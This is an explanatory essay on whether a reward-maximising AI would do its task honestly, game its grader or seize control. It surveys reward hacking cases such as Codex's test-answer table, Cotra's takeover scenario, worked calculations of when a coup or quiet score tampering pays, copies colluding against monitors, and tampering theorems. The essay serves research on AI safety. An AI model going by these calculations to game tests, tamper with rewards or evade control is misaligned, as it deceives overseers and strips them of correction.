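# Would a reward-maximising AI do its job or seize control?

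## What a reward maximiser is and what doing its job well would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task. A grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant or an agent (a program that can run commands, edit files and carry a task through many steps). Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it in *Lecture 3* of his course as the essential step in training the most capable models.

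A reward maximiser is a model that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It is a theoretical extreme of what such training might produce. Real models are messier, but one that aims at its score some of the time should behave in some of the same ways. It might do the work people give it, produce work that only looks good to the grader, or try to take over the process that assigns the score. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests is about the simplest case in which all three are possible.

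### Training in four steps

Suppose a user of a software library that handles dates reports that adding one month to 31 January crashes the program instead of returning the last day of February. A coding agent, a language model with access to the files and a command line, has to fix the bug. Developers often build such tasks from changes programmers have already made to real projects. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one procedure, in which agents take a project as it stood before the change and package it with a problem statement, a reference solution and a verifier, a program that checks the result.

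First the model works through a series of steps. At each step it writes out some reasoning and takes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the computer returns the output. *SWE-World* (2026) formally describes the process this way. After perhaps forty steps, the model submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

Then the grader, meaning whatever produces the reward, scores the patch. In the *SWE-World* set-up, the grader is a suite of tests, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if every required test passes. Where quality is more a matter of judgement, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output. Lambert describes the same loop with a reward model in place of the tests in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Either way, the result is a number that leaves out much about the quality of the work. *Reward Engineering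 for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the goals that designers have to turn into that number. Under a pass/fail rule, a clean repair of the date library and an unreadable one earn the same reward if both pass.

In the third step the score becomes an update. An optimiser changes the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and so makes the agent's actions more or less likely in similar situations. How hard it pushes on an action depends on the return, the sum of the rewards from that action onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

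Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 Redwood Research essay by Alex Mallen, explains that in the basic form of the method the push is proportional to the return. If the only reward arrives at the end and γ is 1, all forty of the agent's actions have the same return, including the wrong turns. If γ is 0.9, the first action's return is only about 0.016. Many algorithms also subtract the average score of other attempts at the same task, so a pass counts most on tasks the agent usually fails.

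Finally, the developers deploy the updated model, and it starts working for real users. Training can continue after deployment. Alibaba's Qwen Team reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that it collected more than 125,000 records of the company's software engineers working with a coding assistant. The team used the engineers' reactions as a training signal, which made them both users and graders. Many other users leave no signal that reaches an optimiser.

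An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. In the date example, it is the forty steps, but an episode need not match a single conversation. If the developers then ask the agent to check its own patch for mistakes, and score that review separately, the review is a second episode even though it is in the same transcript. Work from many transcripts can also form one episode if a single score covers it all. The length of the episode strongly affects what a reward maximiser could attempt, because one that cares only about the current episode has to get whatever it wants before the episode ends.

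### Reward as a signal and reward as an aim

None of the four steps requires the model to know that reward exists. The optimiser uses the score to change the weights, but the score need not appear in anything the model reads. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Reward shaped the agent's behaviour, but the agent was aiming at neither the reward nor the coin.

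Training on bug reports could likewise produce quite different agents. One tries to fix bugs, and another has a collection of habits that happened to score well. A third has worked out that its patches are scored, has some idea of what the scorer checks, and picks its actions to score well. If the tests are good, all three may submit the same patch and receive the same update, so nobody can tell from the training record alone which agent they have. Researchers disagree about which kind training tends to produce.

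Saying that the third agent "wants" reward is shorthand for predicting that it will act differently if its beliefs about the grader change while the user's request stays the same. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, measure reward-seeking in roughly this way. Researchers can run this test without first deciding whether a language model has desires.

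It also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. A model can hack out of narrow habit, for example by inserting a marker that skips difficult tests, without reasoning about how it is scored. A reward-seeker can also get through training without cheating if honest work happened to earn reward.

A model that aims at reward could be aiming at the test result, the score in the log or the value that the optimiser uses. These normally agree. Redwood Research points out that a model seeking the optimiser's value would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that value, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low score. A model that aims at passing tests would have no reason to exploit the bug.

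Three terms for models of this general kind are easy to confuse:

- A reward-seeker represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.
- A fitness-seeker aims at reward or at something close to it, such as the reinforcement of a single action or being the model that the company deploys.
- A schemer performs well in training only as a means to power, which it wants for some longer-term goal; *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls that goal "almost-arbitrary".

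The terms overlap, because "reward-seeker" in this sense describes how a model behaves, while the other two describe what it is ultimately after. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses that approval to protect some other aim. A schemer that follows its grader during training would therefore show up as a reward-seeker on their measure. (All of these models can be said to play the training game: they behave so as to score well while knowing what is scored.)

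Redwood Research sorts models by their final aim and describes an experiment, the "honest test", that could help developers tell them apart. Developers truthfully offer the model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows that the developers may then refuse to deploy it. A model that wants to be deployed should turn the offer down to hide its aim, and a schemer has the same reason to do so. These predictions assume that the model believes the offer, and Mallen thinks it is quite plausible that it would not.

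### Three ways to pass the tests

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives a coding agent a directory with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a set of test cases, and the script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can read, edit and run any of them. If the date library were put into that directory, the agent could use any of three strategies.

The agent can do the work as intended by rewriting the month arithmetic to give the right answer for every date. It can also satisfy the grader without doing the work. If the test file holds twelve dates and their correct answers, the agent can write a function that looks up those twelve and still crashes on 31 January of any other year. Or it can take control of the grader, for instance by editing the script to report a pass whatever the solution returns.

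The last of these is reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces or records the reward rather than the work itself. Seizing control is a far more ambitious form of the same strategy, in which a model removes humans' ability to set its reward, correct it or shut it down. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that sufficiently capable models trained on human approval would end up seizing control. Editing a test script is a much smaller step, and an agent that does it has shown very little about whether it could or would seize control.

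Under the pass/fail rule, the honest repair and the table of twelve dates both earn a reward of 1, and the optimiser strengthens whichever one the agent produced. A reward maximiser doesn't prefer either for its own sake. If it estimates that a real repair has a 70% chance of passing every test and the table has a 95% chance, it will write the table. If the grader also tests dates that the agent has never seen, the table's chance of passing falls to nearly zero and the maximiser will do the repair. Whether such a model works honestly therefore depends as much on the grader as on the model.

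A coding agent has produced something close to the table in practice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents thirty large programming tasks, each with a visible test suite and a hidden one that combined the same features in more realistic ways. Asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the table because it selected the candidate with the best score on the visible suite.

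No weights changed in this experiment, and the search procedure made the final choice, so the experiment is poor evidence that Codex has any settled aim. But it shows that selecting by score can put a worthless program ahead of a half-working one.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. Far more often, the agents built each feature separately and never made the features work together. In one such case, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate cheating, but it still counts as reward hacking under their measure, which is the gap between the two pass rates. An agent can score highly on weak tests because it cheated or because it tried sincerely but lacked the ability to do better, and the two problems need different remedies.

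The Qwen Team found a similar pattern during training. They compared a coding model trained on test results with one trained under an additional monitor, which penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. Averaged over three benchmarks, the first model passed about 69% of the time and the second about 61%. When passes flagged by the monitor are excluded, the figures are 40% for the first and 61% for the second. These results call for some caution because the same monitor both penalised shortcuts in training and flagged them in the count, so the second model could have learned to avoid whatever the monitor looks for.

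An automated review of training runs in *The Verification Horizon* flagged tampering with the tests' expected results in 3.7% of runs and with the evaluation machinery in 8.3%. Those runs passed less often (47% and 41% of the time) than runs overall (60%), while runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. These are correlations, and an agent may well tamper only once it is already failing. But the Qwen Team had hardened the environment beforehand, and the figures at least fit the idea that how much reward an agent gains by attacking a grader depends on how well the designers have protected it.

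A workable standard for doing the job well is whether the person who set the task would still accept the work after inspecting all of it, including the parts that no test reaches. Earning a high reward is not enough, and following the written instructions is not always enough either, because they are often a poor record of what anyone wanted. Among tasks drawn from real projects, the Qwen Team found some with instructions only a few words long, and others whose tests required a spelling mistake from the original code. An agent that spells the word correctly fails such a test, and a reward maximiser that can read the test will copy the mistake. The standard is easy to apply to a date library, but it may be impossible to apply to a long piece of research that nobody has time to check.

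### Four questions in one

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also by Mallen, distinguishes the danger of work that only looks good from the danger of an AI seizing control. It calls the first "Potemkin work" and describes it as a substantial risk already. It calls the second "outcome enforcement" and predicts it mainly from systems so capable that force has become the most reliable way to get what they want. A reader can accept the first danger without accepting the second. Whether a reward-maximising AI would do its job or seize control is therefore better treated as four separate questions.

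1. Does training produce a model that aims at reward? High scores cannot settle this, for the reason given above: a bug-fixer, a bundle of habits and a reward-seeker can all earn them. The useful evidence comes from cases where the grader's preference and the user's request pull apart.

2. If a model does aim at reward, is its best-scoring work good work? This depends on the grader, and it has an answer wherever someone can check the work by a better method than the one that produced the reward, as the hidden tests did for the C compiler.

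3. Would seizing control score higher still? For the date library it plainly would not, since a correct patch already earns the maximum and an attack on the grader adds only risk. The answer could change for a model with long episodes, wide access and a grader it cannot otherwise satisfy. Arguments from incentives and mathematical theorems bear on this more directly than present-day experiments do, because nobody can run the decisive experiment safely.

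4. Does any of this carry over to deployment? A user who asks for a repair to the date library may run no tests and assign no score. A model that learned to pursue reward might then act as though it were still in training, or fall back on whatever other motives it has. Redwood Research regards the matter as genuinely ambiguous, even for a model whose aim is known to be reward on the current episode.

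## When seizing control would earn more reward than doing the job

Seizing control would gain a model nothing on a task like the date library. Anyone who expects a reward maximiser to try it therefore has to describe a situation in which control would earn more reward than either honest work or ordinary cheating. Ajeya Cotra gives the best-known description of such a situation in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022).

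### Cotra's argument

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research through a computer, as a remote employee would. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and then goes through reinforcement learning on everything from maths puzzles to business advice. Human judgement supplies much of the reward. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks" and makes three assumptions about it:

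- **Racing forward.** Magma trains the most powerful model it can, and does not stop short of models that could defeat all of humanity if they were so inclined.
- **The method scales.** More of the same training, on larger models and harder tasks, eventually produces models that can advance science and technology by themselves.
- **Naive safety effort.** Magma works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday situations but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

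She finds the second assumption plausible and adopts the other two as a starting point for discussion, without claiming they are true. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. In her own main forecast, progress is slower and different models divide the work.

In the story, training first makes Alex a capable planner with a broad understanding of the world. Alex also comes to understand its own training, because Magma wants it to master machine learning, among other subjects, and because every human rating carries some information about the rater. Cotra compares Alex to a student of English who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

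Sometimes a rater is wrong and Alex knows better, so agreeing with the rater earns more reward than telling the truth. The best-scoring policy is therefore to play the training game, which means being honest except when deception would earn more reward. Magma can correct the deceptions it finds, but as long as a few rewarded ones remain, a policy of always being honest scores lower than a policy of watching for chances to deceive. Cotra does not think this behaviour would be catastrophic by itself, since people flatter their bosses and teachers all the time.

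The danger arises when Magma deploys Alex, running hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies. Part of the copies' research goes into making further copies cheaper and more capable. The staff soon cannot follow the work, so they base the reward on crude measures such as whether profits are rising. Meanwhile, the copies get better at whatever they would need to do to take control of the process that sets their reward. At some point, Cotra argues, trying to take control has a higher expected reward than continuing to do the job.

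She stresses that this would be a case of Alex generalising well. Engineers want a model to carry what it learned in training into new situations. If Alex learned to make creative plans for earning reward, a takeover is the same skill applied successfully somewhere new. Better generalisation cures many everyday faults in AI models, but it would make this one worse. (Cotra also expects models with quite different aims to seek control, because humans who can retrain a model can frustrate almost any aim it has; several theorems try to make that idea precise.)

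### Does reward have to fall short?

The argument works only if cooperating earns Alex less than the maximum reward. Cotra expects this mainly because training would stop working if Magma gave Alex the maximum every time. The optimiser needs a gradient, a direction in which to change the weights, and it has one only if better work earns more reward. She adds that humans would sometimes withhold reward by mistake.

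The premise is correct during training, because if every patch to the date library scored 1, subtracting the average score would leave zero for each of them and the model would learn nothing. But the differences in reward can be small. Suppose that Magma gave 0.99 for bad work and 1 for good work. If it subtracted the average and multiplied the size of each update by a hundred, the weights would change exactly as they would with scores of 0 and 1. A model that did good work half the time would average 0.995, so it would have very little to gain from seizing control. This would deter an attempt only if Magma reserved a far lower score for models that try to seize control. If Magma compressed that score into the same narrow range, the maximiser would make the same choice as it did before the scores were compressed.

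Once a deployed model's weights no longer change, its rewards don't have to provide a gradient. Its developers can record a reward of 1 for every task it completes, and Cotra's premise doesn't apply. This doesn't happen in her story because Magma keeps training Alex on the research work it does. That may well be realistic. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research expects companies to want to train on real use, since sloppy work makes their models less valuable. But developers choose whether to keep training, and how much more reward the model would earn by seizing control than by doing its job depends partly on that choice.

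### The odds at which an attempt pays

A short calculation shows how large a gap matters. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and Cotra gives nothing like it. Let 1 be the maximum reward, and let *w* be the expected reward of the model's best option short of seizing control. An attempt to seize control succeeds with probability *p* and then earns 1. If it fails, the model gets *f*. The attempt has an expected reward of *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which is greater than *w* when

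p > (w − f) / (1 − f)

| Situation | w | f | The attempt pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does well, and failure earns nothing | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The model does badly, and failure earns nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The model does well, and failure brings a heavy penalty | 0.95 | −10 | about 0.995 |
| The model does well, and a failed attempt usually goes unnoticed | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

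A maximiser that is doing well should therefore be very cautious about open rebellion, and a penalty makes it more so. The last row is less reassuring. A penalty deters only if the model expects someone to notice the failure, and a quiet attempt that costs almost nothing when it fails can be worth making at even odds. (Punishing the attempts that developers do catch may also teach a model to hide the next one.)

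Because *w* covers cheating as well as honest work, a grader that is easy to fool gives the model a high *w* and so little reason to seize control. If the developers close the loopholes but leave the tasks as hard as before, *w* falls, and trying to seize control becomes worthwhile at a lower chance of success. The combination to avoid would be a strict grader and a task that the model cannot do. Redwood Research reports that current models seem especially likely to misbehave when a task is very ambitious or impossible, perhaps because they cannot succeed without cheating. This is weak evidence about takeover, but cheating and takeover both become more attractive when the model cannot earn the reward honestly.

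The calculation also assumes that reward has an upper limit. If a model that had seized control could set its reward to any number, and valued reward in proportion to its size, no reward for doing its job would be high enough to compete. *Fitness-Seekers*, an earlier Redwood Research essay, gives one reason to expect a limit. Common training algorithms cap how far one update can change the probability of an action, so beyond some point a higher return doesn't change the weights any further. A model trained this way could plausibly come to care about return only up to a point.

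### How long the model has

Seizing control takes time, during which the model earns no reward for its work. Suppose that an attempt is certain to succeed, that it takes one step with no reward, and that the model then gets 1 at every later step. Doing its job would earn 0.9 at every step. Over an episode of *T* steps, seizing control earns *T* − 1 and doing the job earns 0.9*T*, so seizing control earns more only if the episode is longer than 10 steps. If the attempt takes 100 steps, the episode has to be longer than 1,000.

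Discounting has much the same effect. If a model maximises reward over an endless future but gives later rewards less weight, the one-step coup earns more reward than doing the job only if the discount factor γ is above 0.9, and the hundred-step coup only if γ is above roughly 0.999.

A longer episode cannot make up for poor odds, however. If failure means no reward for the rest of the episode, the one-step coup needs a success probability of about 0.95 in a 20-step episode and about 0.91 in a 100-step one. As episodes get longer, the required probability approaches the wage of 0.9 but never falls below it, because in this calculation extra length only reduces the share of the episode lost to the delay.

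Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode, so delaying an attempt to seize control doesn't reduce their reward as long as the attempt finishes in time. Redwood Research points out that a model scored after building one training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity before it receives its score. This is much more plausible if the model regards its whole deployment as one long episode. Developers could unintentionally cause it to do so if they keep training it during deployment and score each action by its estimated contribution to the deployment's overall success. Redwood Research warns that the model might then come to see the entire deployment as its current task.

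### Changing one score or disempowering everyone

So far "control" has meant whatever gets the model its maximum reward. A model that aims only to maximise reward in a single episode may need very little control, and it has no use for armies or data centres. An agent working on the date library, for example, could overwrite its score after the tests run and before the optimiser reads it. Once the update has gone through, the model has achieved its aim, and that may hold even if someone finds the altered file the next morning.

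A model that tampers with its score also needs lasting control if the score can be changed later. Developers often discover a fault in old work, and a natural response is to correct the reward and train on the episode again. Repeated corrections of this kind would favour models that care about the final score, however late it arrives. Such a model has to ensure that nobody ever reverses its tampering. In Cotra's story, Alex takes the data center by force, edits the record and then has to defend the building against people who would enter a very negative reward. A model also needs lasting control if it wants high reward in all future episodes, or if it cares about the raters' continuing belief that it has done well, since they could revise that belief at any time.

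Seizing control could also become necessary if people guarded the scoring system so well that the AI could reach it only by overpowering them. Good security makes tampering less likely to succeed, which lowers *p*, but it also means that any successful attempt will be more serious.

Editing a score and staging a coup also have different values of *p* and *f*. A quiet edit may have a fair chance of success and lose little if it fails, as in the last row of the table, whereas a failed coup is hard to overlook. We should therefore expect tampering to be much more common than rebellion, and to appear much earlier, even in a model that would rebel if the odds were good enough.

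### Why a reward-seeker might be the safer kind of misaligned model

The central case in Alex Mallen's essays for Redwood Research, taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is a model whose only goal is high reward on the current episode. Several features should make such a model easier to manage than a schemer.

A reward-seeking model's episodes may be short, and it shares no goal with its own copies. Two copies working on separate episodes gain nothing from each other's scores, and Redwood Research expects that one would readily report the other for a reward. Developers could therefore use one copy to monitor another. A scheming monitor might let an attack through because it shares the attacker's goal, but a reward-seeking monitor is better off reporting the attack, at least while humans can recognise one when it is pointed out. Once attacks are too subtle for that, an accurate report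 may earn nothing.

Copies might still find a way to cooperate. The one that ends up in control of the reward system could promise to reward the others for their help. In theory they shouldn't believe it, because it won't need them after the takeover. They might also hold back and let others take the risk if every copy gets rewarded regardless. But giving a copy a high score takes almost no effort, so Redwood Research thinks that even a slight regard for the others, or a rough habit of honouring bargains that are easy to keep, could be enough for the copy in control to keep its promise. Mallen says he takes little comfort from the difficulty of collusion. He also mentions a stranger possibility, raised by Carlsmith, that a short-sighted model might suspect it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over and rewards those who help.

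A reward-maximising model's goal is easy to satisfy, and this changes the choice between seizing control and doing the job more than any other feature. The goal is a high number in a log, which developers can provide, so the model does not compete directly with humanity as a schemer seeking the world's resources would.

### Changing the terms

Redwood Research uses the term "satiation" for giving a model most of what it wants, such as a high reward, for as long as it appears to cooperate. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the idea to Cotra's story. The developers run experiments and find that Alex would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. They also learn that Alex wants them to compute a weight update with a reward of 1, but does not care whether they use the updated weights. So after each task they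 compute the update and leave the deployed model unchanged. They add a small bonus for good work, and Alex loses the reward if they catch it undermining their control.

To set the payment, developers would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the model is roughly indifferent. The model should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than 0.99 multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep paying, so a reputation for keeping promises matters as much as the payment. If the model is 95% confident, the threshold is about 0.94. If it is only 50% confident, the threshold drops to about 0.5, and even a generous payment does little to deter a takeover.

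A true maximiser would keep working for the bonus, however small, but real models might not. The pursuit of reward may keep a coding agent going after its tenth failed test, so a satiated agent might give up sooner. But satiation might make a model more helpful if the pursuit of reward was crowding out a real wish to help.

That depends on what else the model wants, though. Redwood Research considers a model whose motivation is 90% wants that are easy to satisfy and 10% ambition. Once the easy wants are satisfied, ambition is its only active motive, although the fear of losing what it was given would still hold it back. Finding out what a model wants is also hard. When offered a choice between a donation to charity and a chance of something it might prefer, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. This may have been true, or the model may have thought it shouldn't admit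 to them. If the developers continue training during deployment, they again need some actions to earn more reward than others, so satiation works less well.

A simpler option is to hand out smaller tasks. A company could ask many separate agents to improve one part of the training process each, on a limited budget, instead of asking one agent to advance the frontier of AI. Each agent would have less time and less access, so *p* would be lower, and each would seek a different reward. The drawback, which Redwood Research compares to that of bureaucracy, is that the agents would cooperate less well towards the overall goal. A company in a race might not accept this until it had seen alarming behaviour from agents with large tasks.

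The third option is to change what the training itself rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary training strengthens an action by the whole return that follows it, MONA uses only the action's own immediate score, which has two parts:

r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the ordinary reward for the step, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens next. In terms of the one-step coup, MONA sets γ to zero, so a model gains nothing by giving up reward now to control it later, unless the overseer approves of the step that makes this control possible. The model can still learn long plans, but training only pushes it towards plans whose usefulness the overseer can see. The paper proves that an agent trained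 this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

One of the paper's experiments resembles the date library example. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model earned reward for the first step if the tests were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made the second step trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote much better code. The results held over ten runs of each method.

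This is good evidence that MONA can stop a model from setting up an easy score for itself one step ahead, but the agents in this experiment took only two steps and were nowhere near able to seize control. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prevent a cheat that takes a single step, and that it leaves an incentive for the model to mislead the overseer about whether a step is wise. If the overseer's approval starts to depend on outcomes, the original problem can come back. The method also reduces performance, because the model will not learn excellent strategies that nobody understands in advance. The paper's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that won a famous game with a move experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems with strongly superhuman abilities and do not recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks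 too limited to justify the lost performance.

### When force is more reliable than trust

Mallen accepts that reward-seekers are less dangerous than schemers, but he doesn't think they will stay safe just because they are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research argues that a reward-seeker could still gain from outcome enforcement, which means seizing control to guarantee its reward. Suppose a satiated model values cooperation at 0.99 out of a possible 1, because there is a small chance that the developers break their word, lose their jobs or make a mistake. If an attempt to seize control has a 0.999 probability of success, and success earns 1 while failure earns nothing, the attempt has the higher expected reward. The gain is tiny, but a maximiser has no competing goal that would lead it to forgo it. The developers would also be making their promises during a chaotic technological upheaval, when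 promises are harder to rely on.

Earlier Potemkin work could make seizing control easier. If previous AI systems have filled a company with such work, the staff may no longer know what is really happening, and a model could steer the company without their noticing. A model might also start unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers (Mallen calls this a rogue internal deployment) without planning to take over the world. But those copies would already have something to hide from the developers. They would have a reason to keep hiding it, and could persuade themselves to adopt a more ambitious plan.

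This is a good argument about a very powerful model, but it depends almost entirely on the size of *p*. As long as success is uncertain, even a modest chance of failure outweighs the last percentage point of reward. The argument also depends on how far into the future the model's concerns extend. A model that cares only about one episode's reward has reason to secure its score for perhaps a few hours, and trusting the developers for that long is a small risk compared with trusting them for decades. Mallen shares some of the scepticism that wanting reward on one episode would directly motivate a model to take over the entire world, and he has doubts about whether models powerful enough to do so would still be seeking reward. He concludes more firmly that a model's modest wants don't permanently protect against it taking control.

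### Misconduct that nobody sees

All of these calculations take the model's aim as given. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues more broadly that nearly all reward functions in use depend only on a model's visible behaviour and its effects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. A model that lies undetected receives at least as much reward as an honest one. Byrnes expects sufficiently powerful training to produce a model that likes breaking rules whenever it can do so unseen, and that would escape or amass power if sure of success.

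Byrnes points out that game-playing systems have no trouble learning exceptions, such as that Pac-Man should avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. A model may therefore learn the exception too, even though following the rule alone would be simpler. He also doesn't expect traps to fix the problem. A prisoner who has been caught trying to escape several times has learned which attempts fail, and he will still leave if he later finds the guards gone and the gate open.

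One reply from critics is that the reward for any action covers a limited period, currently a short one, so sneaky behaviour should attract the model only if it pays off within that period. Byrnes answers that a system can plan beyond the period its rewards cover. He gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan. This is a fair point about people, but Byrnes mainly has brain-like systems in mind. It is less clear how far the point applies to language models, especially while most of their ability comes from learning to predict text.

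Another reply is that the overseers do not have to catch everything, but only have to be good enough that the model cannot exploit them systematically. Byrnes says that this misses his claim, which is about what the model would do if it were certain of escaping notice, even if it never gets the chance. He could be right that the model would act if *p* were close to 1, and his critics could be right that *p* can be kept low. The disagreement would then be about how long oversight can keep up.

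A third reply is that looking inside the model would not remove the problem. If developers also reward internal signs of sincerity, the rule becomes "behave unless you can fool that check as well". Byrnes partly agrees. He accepts that some rewards based on a model's internal state, such as rewards for curiosity, have the same weakness, and he has not yet explained in detail which kinds would avoid it.

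### Motives learned earlier

Another objection to Cotra is that Alex would have learned to please people and avoid harming them before it learned to pursue reward. Both lessons are simple, and Alex would have met them constantly from the start of training, because following them would nearly always have scored well. A takeover would go against both for the sake of a later reward.

Cotra replies that throughout training, whenever flattery or concealment scored slightly better than honesty, the optimiser would have weakened any simple wish to help or taught Alex to override it. She also thinks that ordinary moral scruples would not be enough to prevent a takeover. Alex might try to limit the casualties, but she regards letting humans stay fully in charge as an extreme form of rule-following that people in Alex's position would probably not show either.

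Her first point is persuasive for small deceptions, which training would often reward. It is weaker for violence against the raters, which training would never have rewarded because Alex never had the opportunity to commit it. Training would therefore have put much more pressure on Alex's honesty than on any aversion to killing people.

The threshold calculation shows how much such an aversion could matter. Suppose that seizing control goes against the model's other motives by an amount *c*, measured in units of reward. The attempt now pays only if

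p > (w + c − f) / (1 − f)

When *c* is larger than 1 − *w*, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so no chance of success is high enough to make seizing control worthwhile. Any aversion worth more than 0.05 would hold back a model that earns 0.95 by cooperating, but a model that earns 0.5 would need an aversion worth more than 0.5. An ideal reward maximiser has no such aversion, so Mallen's argument about near-certain success holds for it. A real model that merely leans towards reward may have some, and the more it earns by cooperating, the less aversion is needed to hold it back.

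## What the theorems on reward tampering and power-seeking prove

The threshold calculation depends on the odds of success and how bad failure would be, and nobody has good estimates of either for a future model. Several researchers have tried to do without such estimates by proving how an ideal agent would behave, given only a general description of the agent and its surroundings. Those who study reward tampering ask whether an agent that maximises reward would interfere with the source of that reward. Those who study power-seeking leave the agent's goal open and ask whether most goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. Only the tampering results are directly about a reward maximiser, but the power-seeking results bear on Cotra's wider claim that almost any aim gives a model a reason to resist human control.

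### An agent that edits its own inputs

The oldest of these results comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The paper models its agent on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner that weighs every computable explanation of its observations and takes the action with the highest expected payoff across all of them. No real computer could run AIXI. The paper gives the agent a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets the agent change its inputs before receiving them. Because its reward is one of those inputs, the agent can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

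Ring and Orseau also work out how sure the agent has to be that the box exists. Call that confidence *P*, and let *r̄* be the average reward the agent expects if it leaves a real box alone. Relying on the box earns at least *P*, because the reward is 1 if the box is real and can't fall below 0 if it isn't. Ignoring the box earns at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

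P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work needs a confidence of about 0.67, and one that expects 0.9 needs about 0.91. As in the threshold calculation, a higher expected reward from honest work makes the agent more cautious. But here it risks only that reward. Ring and Orseau assume that nothing else in the environment can detect how the agent has set the box, so nobody can catch and penalise it.

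Some agents that don't maximise reward have the same problem. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a fixed goal would use the box to fake the observations that count as success, and that an agent built to make correct predictions would use it to feed itself a predictable signal. They argue that only a knowledge-seeking agent would leave the box alone, because faked inputs would teach it nothing, and conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. But an agent that only wants to learn has no obvious reason to do the job it is given, such as fixing a date library.

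The argument extends to self-protection when the environment can rewrite the agent's code, because the agent could lose reward if its code changed. Ring and Orseau examine a special case in which the only possible replacement for the agent's program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The original program collects the maximum reward from the box for as long as it keeps running. They argue that the optimal reward-maximising agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. They present this as a "statement" backed by an "argument", and do not claim a rigorous proof. Keeping its code intact may also require much less of the agent than seizing control, since an agent under no threat can leave its surroundings alone.

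### Cutting the path from action to reward

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper depends on how it evaluates its plans. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's actions to whatever those actions affect, and on to the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. In the date library example, one path runs through the patch and the test results. Another runs through the test script, and a designer who removes that path removes the incentive to edit the script.

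Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. If a test script computes the reward from a log file, an agent that edits the script tampers with the function, while one that forges the log tampers with the input.

To prevent tampering with the reward function, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends a principle called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent judges each possible future by the reward function in force now, even if its plan would change that function. Suppose it considers replacing the test script with one that always reports a pass. The patch would still fail the current script, so the agent gains nothing from the replacement. However, if developers want to correct a faulty reward function, an agent that judges the future by the faulty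 one may have a reason to stop them, because the correction would change how the agent acts later.

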